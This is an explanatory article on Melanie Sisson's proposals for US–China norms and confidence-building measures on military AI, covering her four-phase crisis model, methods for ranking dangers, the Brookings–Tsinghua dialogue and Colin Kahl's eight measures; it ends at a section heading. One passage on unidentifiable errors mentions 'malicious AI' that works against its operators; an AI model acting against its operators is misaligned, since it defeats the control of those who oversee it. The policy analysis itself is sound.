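# Melanie Sisson's proposals for US–China norms and confidence-building measures on military AI

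## Sisson's early work on military AI and her case for talks with China

Melanie W. Sisson is a political scientist and senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, where she works on deterrence, defence policy and the military uses of new technology. Her Brookings profile, *Melanie W. Sisson*, lists American nuclear strategy as her current focus. According to her Brookings curriculum vitae, she worked from 2005 to 2014 for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research centre. She directed the defence strategy programme at the Stimson Center from 2018 to 2020, then became vice president of analysis at Govini, a company that makes AI software for national security. She joined Brookings in 2021.

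Since 2019 Sisson has written about the danger that military AI could start a conflict or make one worse, and about how the United States and China might prevent this. Both countries' militaries are building AI into sensors, data systems, command networks and weapons. Her main paper on the subject appears in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, with replies from American and Chinese experts. In it she warns that a military AI system may fail, or that a government may use one in a way that provokes the other side, and that the response may then escalate.

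Her proposals use several terms from diplomacy and engineering. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Arms control means that states accept limits on their weapons or on how they use them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear arsenals. A confidence-building measure makes a state's military conduct easier for others to understand, through notification, exchange of information or a hotline, usually without limiting its weapons. For example, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, suggests in his reply to Sisson that the United States and China notify each other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms.

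Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether a system works as specified and suits its intended use. For example, engineers might run a target-recognition program on thousands of pictures of buses and ambulances, in rain and at dusk, and count how often it labels them as military vehicles. A Track II dialogue consists of regular talks between experts from two countries who do not speak for their governments (official talks are Track I). Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and Sisson takes part in it.

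### The 2019 workshop and the two papers of 2021

In August 2019, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stimson Center and the Stanley Center brought experts from governments, companies and universities to New York for two days. Sisson, then at Stimson, wrote the opening summary of the three organizations' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In it she records the participants' views without giving their names or countries, so readers cannot tell whether American or Chinese experts backed a given point.

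The participants discussed not only "killer robots" but also the software that helps commanders make decisions. They feared that people would simply trust systems too complex to understand, and so miss their errors. Pressure to act quickly adds to the problem, because a leader who fears delay may act on whatever the system presents. An arms race could also tempt states and companies to field tools before testing them properly, and to hide what they were doing.

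According to the summary, participants broadly agreed that industry and government should use test protocols and that governments should communicate openly about new AI-based military capabilities. They also wanted common terms for industry, government and diplomacy, since even "autonomy" had no settled meaning. Some doubted that existing international law covered every military use of AI. The participants generally agreed that the risks would call for a mix of self-regulation, transparency and confidence-building measures, and agreements between governments. They did not settle how to combine these or which to try first.

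Sisson's own position is clearer in *War is interested in you*, an essay Brookings published in September 2021. Many in the American defence community then believed that the United States should deter China and Russia by amassing superior high-tech conventional forces. Sisson accepted that machine learning, autonomy and hypersonic missiles would and should enter military use, but she argued that an adversary may misread what the United States is doing with them, and that a series of purchases that each look harmless can add up to mistrust. She concluded that new technologies must be "chosen selectively", with their benefits to the United States weighed against the threat they pose to others and to international stability. The United States could follow this procurement advice without any agreement with China. The essay gives no test for deciding which technologies to reject.

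Two months later she did recommend agreements. *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence* (Sisson, 2021) starts from the premise that deterrence holds as long as each nuclear state believes the other has second-strike capability, meaning it could absorb an attack and still strike back. Sisson then asked which new technologies weaken that belief. She judged that hypersonic missiles do not, because American warheads are numerous and dispersed, some on submarines and aircraft. She found AI more worrying because, combined with modern sensors and uncrewed vehicles, it improves intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which helps a state find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. AI also makes cyberattacks on nuclear command systems more capable. She wrote that nuclear deterrence "would dissolve" if a state believed it had disabled its rival's command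 system.

As a remedy, she proposed stronger cyber defences, modernised air- and sea-based nuclear forces, and two kinds of international agreement. One would limit the harmful effects of ISR, and the other would prohibit physical or cyber attacks on nuclear command, control and communications. She called the difficulties of arms control "well-known and non-trivial" but thought every nuclear state had an incentive to try.

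The ban on attacks is easier to picture because it names a target that is off limits, while surveillance is much harder to restrict. Sisson observed that a state may track nuclear forces as a by-product of gathering information for other purposes, and in the same paper she wanted the United States to keep investing in ISR. She did not say which uses of surveillance either side should give up, or how the other would check that it had.

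### The 2022 brief, the keynote and the testimony

A year later, *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022) takes up testing and dialogue again, but with a more competitive purpose. It offers a strategy to "sharpen America's edge" in talent, standards, research and industrial policy. Sisson is one of five authors, and the brief does not list who wrote which part.

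Two of its recommendations on norms and standards concern military risk. The first is for the US administration to work "with multilateral partners" to ensure that TEVV systems are in place for AI-enabled weapons. The second is for policymakers inside and outside government to hold more frequent expert dialogues with Chinese counterparts about the safety of high-risk uses of AI.

Only the recommendation on dialogue is addressed to China. If the United States and its partners test their weapons well, those weapons become less likely to misfire, but Washington learns nothing about Chinese weapons and Beijing learns little about American ones. Kahl later suggested that the two rivals exchange testing principles, which is a different and more demanding proposal. The brief justifies the dialogue by American interest, because the United States benefits if Chinese experts consider specific risks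 and limit the potential for misuse. That reasoning is compatible with rivalry, and the authors plainly meant it to be. In their section on research, they likewise want American laboratories to join AI safety exchanges with Chinese researchers, a few lines after explaining what the United States must do to "outpace China".

In a keynote speech to an Air Force audience that December, Sisson (2022) gave a fuller reason for talks with China. People in Washington often quoted the Greek historian Thucydides on how the rise of Athens made war with Sparta inevitable, but she noted that they tended to leave out the half of the sentence about the fear this rise caused in Sparta. If fear is also a cause of war, a government can try to reduce that fear instead of having to stop a rival's rise, and she included "robust diplomacy" among the means. The United States and the Soviet Union had spent decades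 learning each other's priorities and red lines, partly through direct military exchanges. The United States and China had never had that familiarity, so each was more likely to alarm the other by accident.

Sisson proposed no limit on military AI in the speech. She wanted more large-scale sensing, more automated detection of unusual activity, and tactics "to test and to probe" how China responds. Better information may well calm fears in Washington, but the probing might not reassure Beijing. It also seems to conflict with her advice in the same speech to take every opportunity not to incite Chinese fear.

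Two months later Sisson (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Melanie W. Sisson before the House Armed Services Committee*, discussed the defence of Taiwan. She argued against trying to restore American dominance in every possible conflict over the island. She called instead for dispersed and mobile forces, uncrewed systems that can launch sensors and anti-ship missiles, "plentiful surveillance" and command systems that can survive electronic and cyber attack. Her written statement recommends neither restraint in military AI nor talks about it. The hearing's focus on the Chinese threat partly explains this, but she did not campaign steadily for AI agreements in these years. Her call for negotiated limits came in the 2021 nuclear paper.

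### Export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of semiconductors and related technology to China. The administration said it wanted to keep China from advancing its military capability faster than the United States could advance its own. A week earlier, Brandt and colleagues had called controls "tailored to advanced military technologies" sensible, but the new ones were much wider. In November, Sisson's *Artificial Intelligence, Geopolitics, and the US-China Relationship* argued at length against the new controls.

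Sisson argues that AI differs from the objects of earlier arms races. A government that wants to hold back a rival's warships knows what it is trying to stop, but nobody yet knows which AI technologies will prove militarily useful, or when, because they come from people solving problems creatively as they arise. Since the United States cannot identify the military technologies in advance and block only those, it can hinder Chinese military AI only by hindering Chinese innovation generally. She found the October list consistent with this, since most of the technologies on it were primarily commercial. Officials described a high fence around a small yard, but she thought the effects were closer to those of damming a river.

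She also expected any slowdown from the controls to be "transient". China had pursued a concerted industrial policy since 2015, and earlier American sanctions had already led its firms to accept high short-term costs to become independent of American suppliers. The damage to relations, however, would last. The controls turned what she called moderated competition into open antagonism, and they used up a threat that Washington might have saved to deter an attack on Taiwan.

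Sisson gave no estimate of how long a "transient" lead would last, which matters because even a temporary lead can be worth having. She recognised that the administration was counting on the controls to provide enough time to secure a durable military advantage. She doubted this would work, because the American armed forces had their own trouble modernising and because no government decides where innovation happens. Her argument also raises a problem for the narrower controls that the five-author brief had approved. If no one can say which technologies will matter militarily, it is hard to tailor controls to them, except where a product is already plainly a weapon.

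In 2025 she returned to the question in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, a collection of short essays. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong language model, after working under the American restrictions. Sisson took this as a warning that such restrictions can achieve only so much. She suggested that Washington concentrate on making America strong, and that it consider replacing "possibly fruitless" attempts to slow Chinese industry with work to make AI less likely to cause, complicate or accelerate armed crises. She called this exchange "a tradespace worth exploring" but expected a hawkish Congress to obstruct it. She did not say which controls Washington should lift first or what Beijing should give in return.

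Supporters of the controls answer that they protect national security even if some chips get past them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted the United States to keep "as large a lead as possible" in foundational technologies. In the same Brookings collection, Elham Tabassi reports that senior officials who ran the controls under Biden still consider them essential but think they need better coordination. On this view, a rival with fewer advanced chips can do less with AI, including in its military, and it would be reckless to help that rival for the sake of talks that may produce nothing.

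The collection has evidence for both sides, as of the first half of 2025. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, agrees with Sisson. He writes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He concedes that China wanted technological independence long before 2022, but holds that the controls increased the scale and speed of its effort. Tabassi notes that Huawei has introduced chips with roughly 60% of the performance of the H100, a leading processor from the American firm Nvidia.

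The shrinking gap is evidence against the view that the controls would stop Chinese laboratories from catching up. It does not show how advanced those laboratories would have been with free access to American chips, which is the central question in the dispute. Both sides can cite the Huawei figure, because China was building substitutes but they were still considerably weaker. These numbers are good evidence for Sisson's claim that controls cannot halt Chinese AI. She also suspects that the controls are fruitless, but the success of one model, or even several, is not enough to show that.

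### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and its glossaries

Sisson thought Track II dialogues were one place where work on reducing crises could go forward. She belongs to one that began before she joined Brookings. Chris Meserole, who helped start it and co-wrote the 2022 brief, described its origins at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Around 2018, he said, people in both capitals talked a lot about an AI arms race, but there was little trust and hardly any communication between the two sides on the subject. The founders chose a bilateral format because, in Meserole's view, useful norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread from there.

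*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds of talks, held in Beijing, in Munich and online. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead them. The experts discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how human oversight could prevent escalation, whether to limit the data used to train such weapons, and what part the two countries should play in building international norms. Both teams affirmed that the weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and agreed that more testing and evaluation was needed. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on a five-step scale from semi-automated to fully automated. Allen argued that once armed forces have built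 a technology into their plans, they will be much less willing to give any of it up.

The organisers kept these meetings confidential at first and found ways to get past prepared statements. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems fail. Meserole considered these memos among the most valuable things the dialogue produced, because if each country believes the other does not understand the dangers and is skipping safeguards, each has a reason to skip them too. A written account of failures from the other side removes that reason. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios in which an accident happens and nobody can tell whether China or the United States is responsible. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side.

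The two teams compiled glossaries because they used the same words differently. Each team wrote its own definitions instead of trying to merge them, so that readers can compare the two. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024) lists the six terms they started with, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The American glossary (Brookings 2024) appeared on 30 August 2024. Its compilers added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

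Some entries set out substantive requirements. Under "meaningful human control", for instance, the American text requires that operators make informed and conscious decisions, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the action is lawful, and that designers have tested the weapon and trainers have prepared its users. A Chinese official can use this entry to see what American experts would take an American promise of human control to include. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said at the Brookings webinar that the discussion of this term showed how different technological traditions and security cultures shape each side's understanding.

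That makes the glossaries a small working example of a confidence-building step. They limit no weapons, but they make each side's statements easier for the other to interpret. The five recognised nuclear powers published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue, said this precedent had encouraged the teams. Governments, however, wrote the nuclear glossary. Although the AI definitions often quote official documents, according to the Brookings text none of them is authoritative and official policy will supersede them, so neither military would be bound by the experts' definitions in a crisis.

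Evidence that the dialogue influenced the two governments comes mostly from people involved in it. At the webinar, Kahl pointed out that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before the two presidents endorsed the principle in November 2024. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, went further and credited the glossary. But the April 2024 account lists the agreement on nuclear decisions months before the glossary came out, so publication can hardly have produced it. It is plausible that the dialogue influenced the governments indirectly, since the teams worked discreetly in part to prepare the ground for official talks, but the order of events does not prove that it did.

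R. David Edelman, an American participant, makes a more modest case in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference. He says outside experts have time to discuss one problem for a hundred hours, which officials rarely do, and governments can take up the experts' ideas or disown them completely. He describes the talks as based on mutual interest, without mutual trust.

Sisson suggests that risk reduction should replace the effort to slow China down. Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the dialogue's meetings harder to hold, which supports Sisson's view that pressure leaves less room for talks. But the meetings continued. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count fourteen rounds by June 2026 and report that the two presidents agreed in May to launch an official dialogue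 on AI. Xiao was still complaining then about export controls and Washington's language about winning a race. Talks and controls have coexisted since 2022, so an American government can keep the controls and still adopt the rest of Sisson's proposals.

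## Sisson's model of an AI-powered military crisis and how to choose what to govern

Sisson's main paper is about how the United States and China might choose an agenda for talks. She wrote its opening essay. The Brookings paper came out in mid-November 2025. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy posted Xiao Qian's part under the date 18 November, and Brookings (2025) announced the whole paper on Bluesky the next day.

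Sisson wants to make states less likely to use AI-enabled military systems in ways that harm civilians, and she worries most about harm to whole societies or to the survival of the human species. She gives the Chinese and US governments a special responsibility to prevent such harm because their countries lead in developing and spreading AI. Her aim is broader than her model, which describes a new crisis between states. For example, an AI targeting error could kill civilians in the middle of a war without starting a new crisis.

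Sisson distinguishes two forms of cooperation: a governance regime, which makes an AI-powered military crisis less likely, and a preparedness regime, which reduces the harm if one happens anyway. A joint rule that no drone may fire without a human order would belong to governance. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes something closer to preparedness. He wants a channel through which each side could quickly tell the other when an AI-related incident occurred, which sector it affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, whether there are signs of spoofing (a faked signal), and what the sender has done to contain it. Officials would use the channel to find out what was happening and leave blame for later.

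Governance measures may require or prohibit behaviour, and they range from joint statements and confidence-building measures to binding agreements. Sisson applies them to a state's response to a crisis as well as to the original cause, since a response can set off a further crisis. Governance and preparedness therefore overlap, as when a call that stops a retaliatory strike limits the harm from one crisis and may prevent the next. Sisson defines preparedness but does not develop it, and most of her essay is about what to govern.

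### Four phases and seven sources

Governments can use AI-enabled military platforms to conduct surveillance, process and display data, and deliver conventional, cyber and nuclear weapons. Sisson argues that each new platform adds to the chances that an encounter between two states will turn into a crisis.

Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. It begins when an AI-enabled system fails, or when a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, whether or not it realises the danger. In the action phase, the system does something other states can observe, such as firing a weapon or jamming a radio. The effect phase covers the damage, which may include dead or injured civilians, broken infrastructure, lost military equipment and environmental harm. In the response phase, the harmed state may try to limit the damage at home, engage the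 military it believes attacked it, or retaliate.

Sisson lists seven possible sources for the initiation phase. Three are technical failures and four are government uses. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Source | Type | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | Technical failure | A program trained on few pictures of ferries labels one as a warship, and engineers later find the gap in the data |
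| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | Technical failure | A drone turns towards a foreign aircraft, and engineers cannot work out why |
| Unintentional signal distortion | Technical failure | A solar storm corrupts satellite data, and a warning system reports a missile launch |
| Intentional disruption of function | Government use | A navy uses AI to flood a rival's radar with false targets |
| Intentional destruction of function | Government use | An air force sends autonomous drones to destroy a radar station |
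| Accidental or unauthorised disruption of function | Government use | A drone swarm on exercise jams a foreign aircraft's radio |
| Accidental or unauthorised destruction of function | Government use | An AI-guided cyber tool spreads beyond its target and wipes a power company's computers |

The list is useful because different causes need different remedies. Engineers can find many errors by testing a system before deployment. But testing can't stop a government from deliberately flooding its rival's radar, and preventing an unauthorised attack depends mainly on military discipline and command.

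Some events fit more than one category. If a swarm accidentally jams an aircraft because of an error in its model, the event is both a technical failure and an accidental use. Sisson also groups the "black-box problem" and "malicious AI" under unidentifiable error, though they are different problems. A government would need different safeguards for a model that fails for reasons nobody can trace than for one that works against its operators.

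According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), trust between states suffers badly when a government cannot explain a catastrophic failure or guarantee that it will not happen again. If engineers can identify the error, the government can at least show the other side what went wrong and what it has changed.

The list also leaves out uses of AI that can alarm a rival without disrupting or destroying anything, since all four government uses do one or the other. One example is AI-assisted surveillance of a rival's nuclear forces, which worried Sisson in 2021 and is dangerous because it is effective. It would fit her general description of a use that is "knowingly or unknowingly provocative", but none of her four types covers it.

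Speed creates a similar problem. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that even reliable systems used by responsible operators can create pressure to act visibly before anyone has properly interpreted a warning. Suppose an AI system correctly reports that a rival's ships are leaving port, and a government puts its bombers on alert before finding out that the ships are on a routine exercise. The rival now sees bombers on alert, even though no system has failed and nobody has disrupted anything.

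### How one crisis can start another

A hypothetical incident shows how the phases connect. A gap in training data causes an American surveillance system in the South China Sea to label a Chinese ferry as a warship preparing to attack. This identifiable error starts the crisis (initiation). An American commander trusts the label and orders a drone to fire on the ship (action). The ferry sinks and passengers die (effect). China sends rescue boats, moves warships towards the American vessels and starts jamming American drones (response).

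Chinese leaders can see the drone's attack but not the wrong label on the American screen, so they cannot tell from the attack alone whether the United States made a mistake or chose to sink a ferry. Sisson makes the general point that states observe both failures and deliberate uses as actions by a military platform. In her essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque.

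Now suppose that an AI-enabled system controls the Chinese jamming and, without orders from Beijing, switches to a frequency that American forces also use to relay missile warnings. This accidental disruption starts a second crisis, which goes through the same four phases. Washington sees part of its warning network go silent during a confrontation and has to decide whether a nuclear attack is coming. Experts from a US–China dialogue warned in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

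Better testing of the American software could have prevented the first crisis, but it would not have changed how the Chinese jammer behaved. Sisson therefore wants governments to consider rules for responses as well as initial causes. She fears an "out-of-control spiral" in which each side responds with more AI-enabled systems, which can themselves fail or provoke the other side.

### Why Sisson wants a method first

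There are seven sources of danger and many platforms to which armed forces might add AI, so the United States and China could not negotiate over every danger at once. Sisson therefore wants them to agree on a method for ranking the dangers before they discuss particular measures. In the Brookings paper, she argues that governance measures will be durable and effective only if they rest on an analytical method both sides accept. She also hoped to avoid discussions too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to act on.

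She does not explain why durability depends on a shared method, but one plausible reason is that without one, Washington and Beijing would each be tempted to limit the systems in which the other is strong. A common method would give both governments a reason for their choice beyond their own advantage. It might also help each defend the result at home.

Governments can agree on a measure without such a method, however, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sisson could reply that her claim is about which measures last, and a two-year-old statement is not much of a test of that. But the example does show that the two countries can reach some agreements before they settle how to rank all the dangers.

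### The three methods and their weaknesses

The most familiar of Sisson's three methods is to rank dangers by risk, which she defines as the probability of an event multiplied by the severity of its harm. But she concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any particular AI-powered military crisis, or even of any broad category of crises.

Later work has not solved this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the danger of war between great powers into several rates, including how often they become involved in smaller conflicts, how often those conflicts escalate and how often the parties de-escalate. But it describes AI's effect on these rates in words, such as "somewhat likely" to increase, which can't be multiplied by a measure of seriousness to get a score. It also leaves unresolved whether AI will help people manage crises as much as it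 hinders them.

Seriousness is hard to measure too, although Sisson does not discuss this. To put every danger on one scale, analysts must decide how many drowned passengers are as bad as one disabled warning satellite. Human extinction is even harder to place on that scale, and Sisson names the survival of the species among her main concerns. If analysts assign extinction an enormous severity, it will dominate the ranking even at a tiny probability.

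Her next method uses counts instead of probabilities. Analysts would count the foreseeable scenarios in which each category of AI-enabled system, such as ISR, command and control or cyber tools, could cause a crisis, and give more weight to categories with more scenarios. Sisson admits that nobody can foresee every scenario, so the weights will be "incomplete approximations". The totals also depend on how finely analysts divide the scenarios, since jamming near Taiwan and jamming near the Philippines could count as one or two. A far-fetched scenario also counts as much as a likely one, so a category could rank higher just because analysts had spent more time imagining what might go wrong with it.

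The remaining method ranks systems by how soon they will be ready for military use. A practical advantage is that officials can begin with systems that already exist. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign against Iran. This method would put AI-assisted targeting at or near the top of the list.

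Sisson acknowledges that the method relies on predictions about how fast products will develop, which governments would have to keep updating. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a Pentagon strategy released in January 2026 requires the armed forces to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. A platform that already counts as "in use" may therefore gain new abilities and faults within weeks, which could make it difficult to keep the predictions current. Forecasts can also be too optimistic, as when the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

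Ranking by nearness has another drawback. If John Allen is right that armed forces cling to technologies already in their plans, governments that always start with the nearest systems will focus on those that are hardest to limit. They might have more success with a system that is still five years away.

### A worked example

Governments must also decide how much weight to give to the severity of harm to civilians. Sisson describes three options: ranking dangers by predicted severity; ignoring severity and ranking them by probability, number of scenarios or nearness alone; or combining several criteria. She sees no basis for expecting one method to prevent more crises than another, but she insists that governments should act despite this uncertainty.

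An example with invented numbers shows that the choice makes a large difference. In case A, an ISR system mistakes a civilian ship for a warship. In case B, a drone swarm accidentally jams a patrol aircraft. In case C, a government uses AI to disrupt its rival's nuclear warning system. The seriousness scores are in arbitrary units, and the risk score is probability times seriousness.

| Case | Yearly probability | Seriousness | Risk score | Foreseeable scenarios | Time until military use |
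|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ship mistaken for a warship | 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 12 | In use now |
| B: aircraft jammed by accident | 0.04 | 40 | 1.6 | 20 | Two years |
| C: nuclear warning disrupted | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | Six years |

C ranks first by risk, B by number of scenarios, and A by nearness. If the governments rank by severity alone, the order is C, B, A.

The ranking by risk depends heavily on the probability of C. The table puts it at 0.005, or one chance in 200 each year, which gives C a score of 5. If the probability is really 0.001, C's score falls to 1 and it comes last. C and A have the same score at 0.002, and governments have no accepted method for determining whether the probability of a crisis of this kind is above or below that figure.

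A combined rule could avoid that problem. Suppose the governments consider only cases with a seriousness of at least 40 and then take the nearest one. A drops out, and B comes first because it is two years away and C is six. But the result depends on the threshold they choose. If they lower it to 20, A comes first, and if they raise it to 50, only C remains.

Under these rankings, negotiators would probably discuss how to test recognition software if A came first, drone exercises if B did, and restraint around nuclear warning systems if C did. Each government could work this out in advance and support whichever method put its preferred subject first, so agreeing on a method might be as hard as agreeing on measures.

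Sisson's approach still has some value in that situation because it makes the governments' priorities easier to see. A government that wants to deal with A before C has to explain why a fairly likely accident with limited harm should come before an unlikely disaster, while one that prefers C has to explain why it would put off dealing with a system already in use. These disagreements are about values, so better forecasts would not remove them.

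### From ranking dangers to choosing measures

All three methods rank dangers, but governments also need to know whether they can do anything about the top-ranked danger. Sisson does not ask whether either side could verify that the other was keeping an agreement. If both governments promised not to use AI to disrupt nuclear warning systems, neither could easily check whether the other was complying, because code written by AI and code written by people can bring down a network in the same way. A promise to announce drone exercises is easier to monitor, since the other side can watch for swarms that fly without notice.

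This can change which danger governments should tackle first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advance notice of exercises would remove half the risk in case B, and a promise that nobody can check would remove a tenth of the risk in case C. With the scores in the table, advance notice would remove 0.8 points and the promise only 0.5, so the governments would do better to start with B, even though C is the greater danger.

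Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua also considers feasibility in his essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues. He thinks the sensitivity of nuclear weapons makes mutual transparency unlikely in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust make talks harder. He recommends as much cooperation as possible in less sensitive areas. On military matters, he would have the two countries first deepen the principles they already share and not rush into technical cooperation.

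Some preparedness measures would be useful whichever crisis occurred. Officials could use a channel like the one Qi proposes to clarify an incident whatever its source, including an attack on a ferry, the jamming of an aircraft or the failure of a warning network. The channel would help least with unidentifiable errors, because a government that does not know why its drone fired can only say so, and the other side must decide whether to believe it. But the two countries could set up the channel without agreeing on how likely any crisis is or how to rank them. Preparedness, which Sisson develops least, is therefore an easier place to start than governance.

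## The measures American and Chinese experts proposed in reply to Sisson

Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian replied to Sisson in the same Brookings paper. Kahl gave the most specific list of measures. He was US under secretary of defence for policy from 2021 to 2023 and now directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile, *Dr Colin H. Kahl*. Sun wanted more technical detail and more attention to politics. Xiao doubted that any confidence-building measure would make much progress until the two countries rebuilt some trust.

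### Kahl's eight measures

Kahl looked for "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking whichever dangers turn out to be greatest. He offered them as avenues to explore, so they are much less detailed than draft treaty terms. The table matches them to the seven sources of crisis in Sisson's model. Kahl himself makes that connection only for the definitions.

| Measure | Kind | Sources of crisis it mainly addresses |
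|---|---|---|
| Shared list of failure types and incidents | Transparency | Technical failures |
| Shared definitions of dangerous military actions | Transparency | All four government uses |
| Exchange of TEVV principles and process documents | Transparency | Identifiable errors |
| Notice of AI-enabled exercises in peacetime | Transparency | Accidental disruption or destruction |
| Set procedures for communicating after unintended effects | Transparency | Technical failures and accidents |
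| Protection of official channels from AI fakes | Transparency and limit on use | Intentional disruption |
| Human authorisation of weapons use in peacetime encounters | Limit on use | Technical failures and unauthorised destruction |
| Pledge not to use AI against nuclear command and control | Limit on use | Intentional disruption or destruction |

None of the eight would ban a type of weapon or cap its numbers.

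The shared list and the definitions would give officials a common vocabulary. Suppose a Chinese drone loses its satellite signal for ten seconds near an American destroyer that is testing a jammer. With agreed definitions, both sides would already know whether ten seconds counts as a "disruption of function", but not whether the Americans caused the loss on purpose. Kahl wants the list sorted by Sisson's three criteria of risk, volume and time. Nobody has the probabilities needed to sort by risk, but officials could still agree on names for the failures.

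In the exchange on testing, each government would describe how it checks AI in surveillance, command systems and weapons, without handing over code. It might state the weather conditions in which engineers tested a target-recognition program and who must approve the program again after an update. This could spread good practice for dealing with the errors that engineers are able to find. But the other government could not see whether the engineers followed the procedures described, and it could exploit any gaps disclosed, for example by attacking in fog if the program had never been tested in fog.

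Advance notice of exercises would make commanders less likely to panic. A hundred drones taking off near Taiwan, for example, look much the same whether they are training or attacking. Kahl would add a report on the safety lessons after the exercise.

The set procedures are for use after something has gone wrong. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives two examples: an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. A procedure could settle in advance which office calls its counterpart, how soon, and what it has to report.

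That call is useful only if the person who answers believes it is real. Kahl therefore wants both governments to promise not to use AI to fake or alter official communications, and to agree on ways to verify a text or a voice. Verification matters more than the promise, because a criminal group could also forge a general's voice and would not be bound by a promise between Washington and Beijing. Sisson's seven sources leave out such groups. Sun suggests classifying risks by who starts them, with non-state actors as one class.

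The last two measures would restrict what armed forces may do. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships, though a drone could still fly and track by itself. The rule guards against a machine firing in error, but does little to stop a person from firing because a machine misled them. It would not have saved the ferry in the hypothetical incident, because an American commander gave the order to fire.

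The pledge on nuclear command and control would supplement the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi. It is narrower than the ban on attacks that Sisson proposed in 2021, because it would not cover attacks made without AI.

### The double-distinguishability problem

Kahl expected agreements on military AI to be hard to verify because of what he calls a double-distinguishability problem. Software with military applications, such as a tool for breaking into networks, is likely to be on civilian networks as well as military ones. Even among military machines, a drone or satellite that runs AI looks like one that does not. Inspectors would have to look inside, and what they found could help their own side defeat the system or steal its design.

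Cold War inspectors had a similar difficulty with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, experts developed equipment that distinguished the two missiles by their neutron emissions. Inspectors cannot use a physical measurement like this to determine what an AI model will do.

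The theory behind Kahl's point comes from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in which Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Warships are common but easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did without inspectors. A uranium enrichment plant can supply a reactor or a bomb, so inspection is necessary, but nuclear technology has so few other uses that a government can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its forces. Cyber weapons are hard to recognise and closely tied to other military and civilian systems. States reached almost no agreements on technologies of that kind, and Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to have the same problem. They advise governments to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, but acknowledge that a government can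 then respond only after the damage is done.

A further drawback of software is that a government can update it as soon as the inspectors leave, as Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Several of Kahl's measures avoid these problems. Definitions don't require inspection, and a government soon finds out whether its counterpart calls after a collision. The exchange on testing doesn't require inspection either, although each side largely has to trust the other's documents.

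Giving notice of exercises nearly avoids these verification problems, because the other side can watch the sky. But it cannot see whether an exercise is "AI-enabled", so a government could train with AI-enabled drones that look ordinary and announce nothing. In a related case, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that fear swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Washington and Beijing could likewise announce every exercise with more than, say, fifty drones.

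The rule on human authorisation is hard to verify because an observer cannot tell whether a person or a program released a missile. Governments could add rules about conduct that crews can see, such as how an armed autonomous ship approaches other vessels and how it signals before using force. They have no similar option for the pledge on nuclear command, because a violation would consist of code in a secret network. The measures that are easiest to check therefore tend to restrain armed forces least.

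### Sun on error logs and human control

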